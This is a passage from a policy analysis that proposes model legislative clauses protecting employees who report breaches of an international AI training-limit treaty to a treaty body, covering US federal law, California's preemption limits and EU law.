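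*AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide for legislators published the same month, also lists only American recipients. Ganz and Koch advise against protecting public disclosure in the United States because it would be unprecedented there, although both helped write the paper that recommends it. Reformers evidently have not settled how far beyond official channels an American law should go.

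Amending the AIWPA to name state agencies could make it harder to argue that the bill protects reports to foreign ones. The bill now refers to "a regulatory or law enforcement agency" without specifying which government's. If Congress named state agencies separately, a court could infer that the original phrase meant only federal agencies, and that Congress would have named foreign agencies too if it had wanted to include them.

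Some other proposals would help people who report to a treaty body, though they don't mention treaties. Gitau and colleagues would delete the AIWPA's requirement that the employer failed to respond appropriately to a danger. They would also cover anyone with written permission to use a company's unreleased AI system, which would include many outside evaluators.

The amendments would also treat an employer's withdrawal of a worker's visa petition as retaliation. The worker could stay and work in the United States for up to two years, or longer if her complaint was still pending. This is important for reports sent abroad because a foreign engineer who wrote to an international body could easily be suspected of spying. But the Secretary of Homeland Security would decide whether the worker had shown enough evidence, which could create a conflict of interest if she had accused the government.

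### Naming the treaty body

The model clauses below are original drafting and do not come from any bill or treaty. The first would add a treaty body to a law's permitted recipients:

> A report to a designated treaty body has the same protection as a report to a national regulator. A designated treaty body is an international organisation that checks compliance with an AI agreement to which this country is a party, and that the executive has designated by published order. The term includes inspectors acting under the organisation's authority.

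American presidents already make designations of this kind. Under the International Organizations Immunities Act of 1945, the President can grant legal immunities by executive order to an international organisation that the United States has joined. President Clinton designated the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in June 1997, about six weeks after the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act uses these designations to define which international officials companies may not bribe.

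An AI law shouldn't borrow the whole list, because it includes bodies unrelated to AI, such as the Inter-American Tropical Tuna Commission. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act also lets the President designate further organisations for the purposes of that Act alone, and an AI law could include a similar power.

The President can revoke a designation under the 1945 Act. If an AI law worked the same way, a government that was breaking the treaty could remove its whistleblowers' protection with a single order. Legislators could prevent this by naming the first treaty body in the statute and letting the executive add bodies but not remove them. If that proved too rigid, they could instead delay any revocation by six months and keep the protection for reports already made.

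The clause mentions inspectors because member states would carry out the inspections under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. A Chinese official would be a permitted recipient while working on an authorised inspection, but his ministry would not.

### Making a treaty breach reportable

The contractor's hardest problem was that he had found a treaty breach that might not break any domestic law or put anyone in immediate danger. A second clause would deal with this:

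> This Act protects a person who has reasonable grounds to believe that a report shows an actual, attempted or planned breach of the agreement's limits, or a false declaration, by a company or a public authority. The breach need not violate any other law. The limits are those in force under the agreement on the day of the report.

He would no longer have to show that the model was dangerous, and a reasonable mistake about the size of the run would not matter.

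The last sentence of the clause might face a constitutional challenge in the United States. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group argued that the government had allowed more production of the pesticide methyl bromide than members of the Montreal Protocol had agreed to at their meetings. A federal appeals court held that it could not enforce those decisions, partly because treating them as law might mean that Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body.

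The model clause is easier to defend because a new treaty limit would change only what workers could report, without making any training run illegal. Congress could reduce the remaining doubt by requiring an American official to publish each new limit before the clause applied to it. But if the official delayed, workers who reported breaches of the new limit would be unprotected.

### Answers to inspectors

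People who answer questions need a clause of their own, because they may not know that they are revealing a breach:

> An employer may not retaliate against a person for honestly answering an inspector's question or for giving an inspector a record within the scope of the inspection. This applies whether or not the person suspected a breach, and whether or not answering was part of the person's job.

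The words about the person's job address a problem that Ganz and Koch call "duty speech". Safety researchers routinely raise concerns as part of their work, so employers can argue that the researchers were only doing their jobs, not whistleblowing. A company could make the same argument about an engineer it had sent to meet inspectors.

The Optional Protocol to the Convention against Torture, a human rights treaty, already has a similar rule. The treaty lets an international committee visit prisons and interview people in private, and Article 15 forbids officials to punish anyone for giving the committee information, "whether true or false". Most European countries have joined, but the United States and China have not. The model clause is narrower because it protects only people who report honestly. Governments would probably insist on that limit where a false answer could lead to a needless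 inspection that exposes a company's secrets.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides agree in advance on what inspectors may ask. Staff could then tell their company if an inspector had pressed them for trade secrets. They should be free to do this but not required to, because a requirement could expose a source.

Ganz and Koch would also protect people whom an employer wrongly takes for whistleblowers. This would be valuable if every employee visited the inspectors, since a company that could not identify the real source might punish whoever it suspected most.

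### Contracts that forbid reports

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali and colleagues recount that he risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but other employees may have signed similar agreements and stayed silent.

Under the ban on gagging that Gitau and colleagues would add to the AIWPA, an employer could break the law just by keeping a contract that workers might reasonably read as forbidding reports. But the ban would bind only employers. A wider clause would also cover contracts between companies:

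> A term in any agreement has no effect if it forbids or discourages a protected report to a designated treaty body, or requires a person to tell anyone about such a report.

"Any agreement" would include a developer's contract with an outside evaluation organisation or a data-centre supplier. An early draft of SB 53 shows why the wording matters. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* warned that the draft banned only restrictive rules, regulations and policies, so it probably did not cover agreements with individual employees. The enacted version also mentions contracts.

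### Keeping weights and designs out

A fifth clause would adopt the kind of limits that Baker and colleagues recommend:

> A protected report may state what was done, where, when, by whom and with how much computing power. It may not disclose model weights, training code, training data or chip designs, except through a confidential inspection method that the agreement allows.

The contractor could easily comply by giving the address, the dates and his estimate of the number of chips, which is enough for inspectors to ask for a visit. An engineer whose evidence was in a computer file could send a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Inspectors could not reconstruct the file from the hash, but if they later found the file they could confirm that it was the one she had seen. Baker and colleagues propose using hashes similarly, to check that a company makes the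 same declarations in different places.

Another reason to limit the contents of a report is that the draft treaty would forbid members to share prohibited research, such as methods that greatly reduce the computing power needed for training. A researcher who reports such a method should therefore describe what it achieves and leave out the instructions.

Whistleblowers under pressure will sometimes attach a file they shouldn't have. If they lost all protection as a result, companies would search every report for one forbidden page. It would be fairer to let the company sue over the file but keep the rest of the report protected.

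The US Senate set a comparable limit when it approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. It required the President to certify that samples collected by inspectors in the United States would not go to laboratories abroad. This let inspectors do their work without sending material out of the country that might reveal a company's processes.

An insider who stayed within the limits would also need immunity from prosecution and lawsuits. Federal law already gives immunity for revealing trade secrets in confidence to certain recipients, and Congress could add the treaty body to that list.

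It would also have to change export law. Scher and colleagues point to the rule on "deemed exports", under which sharing controlled technology with a foreign person counts as exporting it. An engineer could therefore break export law by talking to a Chinese inspector in California. A short clause could remove these risks together:

> A report within these limits is not an unlawful disclosure of a trade secret, an export, or unauthorised correspondence with a foreign government.

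Legislatures would have to decide separately whether to protect reports about classified projects. They could let an insider tell the treaty body only that a classified project exists, where it is and roughly how large it is. Many governments would refuse even this. But if the law didn't protect any reports about classified projects, a government could hide any breach by classifying it.

### Direct reports or compulsory transmission

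The clauses above let an insider report directly to the treaty body. Legislators could instead require her to report to a national authority, which would have to forward the report within a fixed time. Each member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has a national authority that deals with the treaty's secretariat, so an AI treaty could use a similar office.

Requiring national officials to forward reports to the treaty body is slower than direct reporting, but it lets them remove trade secrets and spot obvious mistakes first. It is also easier for a legislature to accept, because the insider would never have to contact a foreign body.

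The time limit for passing on a report would have to be short. Ganz and Koch point to the European deadline of three months for feedback, but that is far too slow for the contractor's 30-day training run. If he reported the run on its tenth day and the authority had five days to pass on his report, inspectors would have it by day 15. The run would then have used about 5.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly half the draft treaty's limit. If the authority took three months, inspectors would get the report more than two months after the run ended.

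A law could combine the two routes:

> The authority must send the report to the treaty body within five days, leaving out details that identify the person unless the person agrees. The person may report directly to the treaty body if:
>
> (a) the treaty body has not confirmed receipt within ten days;
>
> (b) the breach would probably be complete, or the evidence gone, before the authority acted; or
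>
> (c) the person has reasonable grounds to believe that a public authority took part in the breach or is concealing it.

The confirmation should come from the treaty body, because an authority could falsely claim to have sent the report. The authority could attach comments but could not delay the report to write them.

This arrangement has a weakness when the state itself is under suspicion. An engineer at a private company may not know whether officials are aware of a secret run, so she would have to guess which route the law allowed her to use. And if insiders normally went to the national authority first, reporting directly to the treaty body would suggest that the insider was accusing the government.

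Baker and colleagues propose regular visits by all staff, which would solve both problems. A treaty with such visits should let everyone report directly, since there would be little sense in requiring staff who already meet privately with an inspector to write to a ministry first. For a treaty without visits, the combined clause is probably the most that national legislatures would accept.

### Changes to European law

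The European Union could make most of these changes by adding a paragraph to Article 87 of the AI Act:

> Directive (EU) 2019/1937 shall also apply to reports of breaches of [the agreement]. For the purposes of Article 6(4) of that Directive, [the treaty body] shall count as a body of the Union. The exclusions for research and development in Article 2 of this Regulation shall not limit this paragraph.

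The paragraph would extend the existing direct route to the AI Office. Its last sentence is necessary because the draft treaty limits training, which the Act mostly does not regulate because of its exclusions.

Some national whistleblower laws might not match the new paragraph. Amending the directive would oblige every member state to update its law, which would give an engineer a firmer claim but take longer. Member states had two years to implement the original directive, and many missed the deadline.

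The EU could not easily cover secret military projects, so France or Germany would need national laws to protect reports about their own military projects. A member state could also act before the EU on civilian projects by adopting the clauses on recipients, treaty breaches, and weights and designs.

EU trade-secrets law shouldn't prevent a member state from protecting reports to a treaty body. It already excuses people who reveal wrongdoing or illegal activity in order to protect the general public interest. A national clause would make it easier to show that reporting a treaty breach met that test.

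### A federal statute

In the United States, these clauses would most naturally go in the act that implements the treaty. Even if that act made the treaty's limits binding on companies, it would still have to add the treaty body as a recipient of protected reports.

Timing is a serious problem with this approach. The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the implementing act until October 1998. If an AI treaty met the same delay, inspectors could be at work for a year and a half before their American sources had any protection.

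When supporters next introduce the AIWPA, they could avoid the gap by including a clause that would take effect only once a president designated a treaty body. However, no such treaty exists, and a clause about foreign inspectors might lose the bill needed votes while both parties are pushing for tougher controls on chips for China.

The Senate has a better opportunity when it considers the treaty itself. It can attach conditions to its approval, as it did for chemical samples, and could bar the President from ratifying the treaty until Congress enacts the whistleblower clauses. Approval requires the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Lau and colleagues put the Democrats at 56 of the 100 seats from January, so a treaty would need at least 11 Republican votes if everyone voted.

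The implementing act should also let anyone who reports a treaty breach skip the AIWPA's first step, a complaint to the Secretary of Labor, and go straight to a federal court. Gitau and colleagues want outside evaluators to have the same choice if the complaint process does not suit them.

### How far California could go

California could protect reports to a treaty body by adding a few words to section 1107.1, but the US Constitution gives the federal government primary responsibility for foreign affairs. Anyone drafting such an amendment would have reason to worry about three Supreme Court decisions that struck down state laws.

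Oregon refused to let people in East Germany inherit property from a relative unless their government met certain conditions, including that it would not confiscate the inheritance. In *Zschernig v. Miller* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court objected that Oregon's judges were deciding which foreign governments deserved trust. A California clause that protected reports to "any foreign authority with adequate safeguards" would have a similar flaw, because state judges would have to compare safeguards in the European Union with those in China.

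In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Massachusetts law that penalised companies doing business with Burma when they bid for state contracts. The court held that federal law overrode it because Congress had passed its own sanctions and given the President discretion over them. If Congress implemented an AI treaty and required workers to report to an American agency first, federal law could also override a California law that encouraged workers to report directly to the treaty body.

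The closest case is *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), because it also involved a California disclosure law. The state had required insurers to publish details of policies sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945, to help Holocaust survivors and their families make claims. The President had agreed with Germany and other countries to settle such claims through a voluntary international process. The court held, 5–4, that California's law interfered with that policy.

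California would have a reasonable defence if no federal policy conflicted with its amendment. Protecting employees from dismissal is a traditional state responsibility, and the *Garamendi* majority suggested that a state law of that kind might be invalid only if it actually conflicted with federal policy. But in *Movsesian v. Victoria Versicherung* (2012), the Ninth Circuit struck down another Californian insurance law, for victims of the Armenian genocide, without finding such a conflict. It concluded that the state's real purpose was to take a position on foreign affairs. If California presented its amendment as a way to verify a treaty, a court might strike it down for the same reason.

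It would be safer for the state to follow a federal decision:

> "Federal authority" includes an international body that the President has designated to receive reports under an AI agreement.

State judges would then not have to assess a foreign government, and the protection would begin only when federal policy supported it. Congress could remove the remaining doubt by stating in the implementing act that states may protect the same reports. California would also have to extend section 1107.1 beyond safety staff at the largest developers, or adding the new recipient would not help the contractor.

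### Secrets, planted reports and reciprocity

The limits on what a report may contain answer most of the objection, which opponents will raise, that these amendments would help rivals steal secrets. A report without weights, code or designs would not let anyone copy a model. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let companies obtain a competitor's weights by hiring one of its employees, and might help foreign powers copy dangerous capabilities.

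Even a location alone can be sensitive, because the draft treaty would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or attack facilities used to develop superintelligence in breach of its terms. A report that a hidden data centre exists could therefore lead to an air strike. Scher and colleagues would require credible evidence and, except in emergencies, milder measures first. Still, a government could reasonably demand that the treaty body verify a site before giving its location to other members.

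National regulators may object that they would be the last to hear about a breach in their own country. They might lose a criminal case if inspectors alerted the company first, or be embarrassed internationally over a breach they would have stopped. The combined clause gives them the first chance to act in ordinary cases. If an insider reported directly to the treaty body, the body could promptly inform the government unless she had accused the government itself.

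Another danger is that a rival's intelligence service could invent a whistleblower to trigger an inspection, either to see inside a laboratory or to disrupt its work. Protecting honest people from dismissal does little to make this easier, because an intelligence service can already send false information under any name. The clauses would not protect a real employee who knowingly lied, and the European directive requires member states to penalise anyone who does so.

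The treaty body would still need to test a report before acting on it. It could ask an anonymous source questions that only a real employee could answer and compare the replies with chip records or satellite images. Baker and colleagues suggest paying any rewards only after inspectors have independently confirmed the allegation. Scher and colleagues leave rewards out of their draft and note that some people may see rewards as paying citizens to defect.

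The most difficult objection is that the duties could be one-sided. If the United States protected its insiders and China imprisoned its own, inspectors would learn far more about American breaches than Chinese ones. Congress could require the President to certify that the other main parties had passed equivalent laws before designating the treaty body. But passing a law is weak evidence of protection in a country whose courts do not restrain the government. Private visits for all staff would be better evidence, because inspectors would notice if the visits stopped or if employees disappeared after attending.

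Congress should not let the President cancel protection for people who have already reported, even if another country breaks its promise, because those people had nothing to do with the breach. The United States also has its own reasons to learn about American breaches, because a company that secretly trained a banned model could wreck an agreement that Washington wanted to keep.

The United States already pays foreigners who report to the SEC. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* discusses two bills, S. 1473 and H.R. 6322, that would reward reports of breaches of AI chip export controls, and foreigners appear to be eligible for these rewards too. Paying foreign insiders to report to the US government weakens any US claim that Americans who report to a neutral inspectorate are disloyal.

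### Why foreign governments are harder to include

The draft treaty would protect reports to any member government as well as to the treaty body. National laws should be more cautious about protecting reports to foreign governments. A treaty body has a defined task, and the treaty can impose confidentiality duties on its staff. Scher and colleagues note that staff of the International Atomic Energy Agency face criminal penalties for leaks. A foreign ministry serves its own state and may pass a report to its armed forces or to a competing company, and the insider's own country can do little in response except complain.

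The draft requires the technical body to share everything with the United States and China, which would largely remove this difference. A legislature would have good reason not to designate the body until the treaty let it withhold whistleblowers' identities and any technical details that other members do not need.

Some foreign regulators deserve different treatment from foreign governments in general, and Congress could make two changes without waiting for a treaty. First, it could name the EU's AI Office in the AIWPA, with the same limits on weights and designs. This would give the engineer who exposed her company's false test results a permitted recipient in Brussels. Second, it could make lying to a listed regulator reportable. Without that second change, her claim would still depend on showing a danger or a breach of American law.
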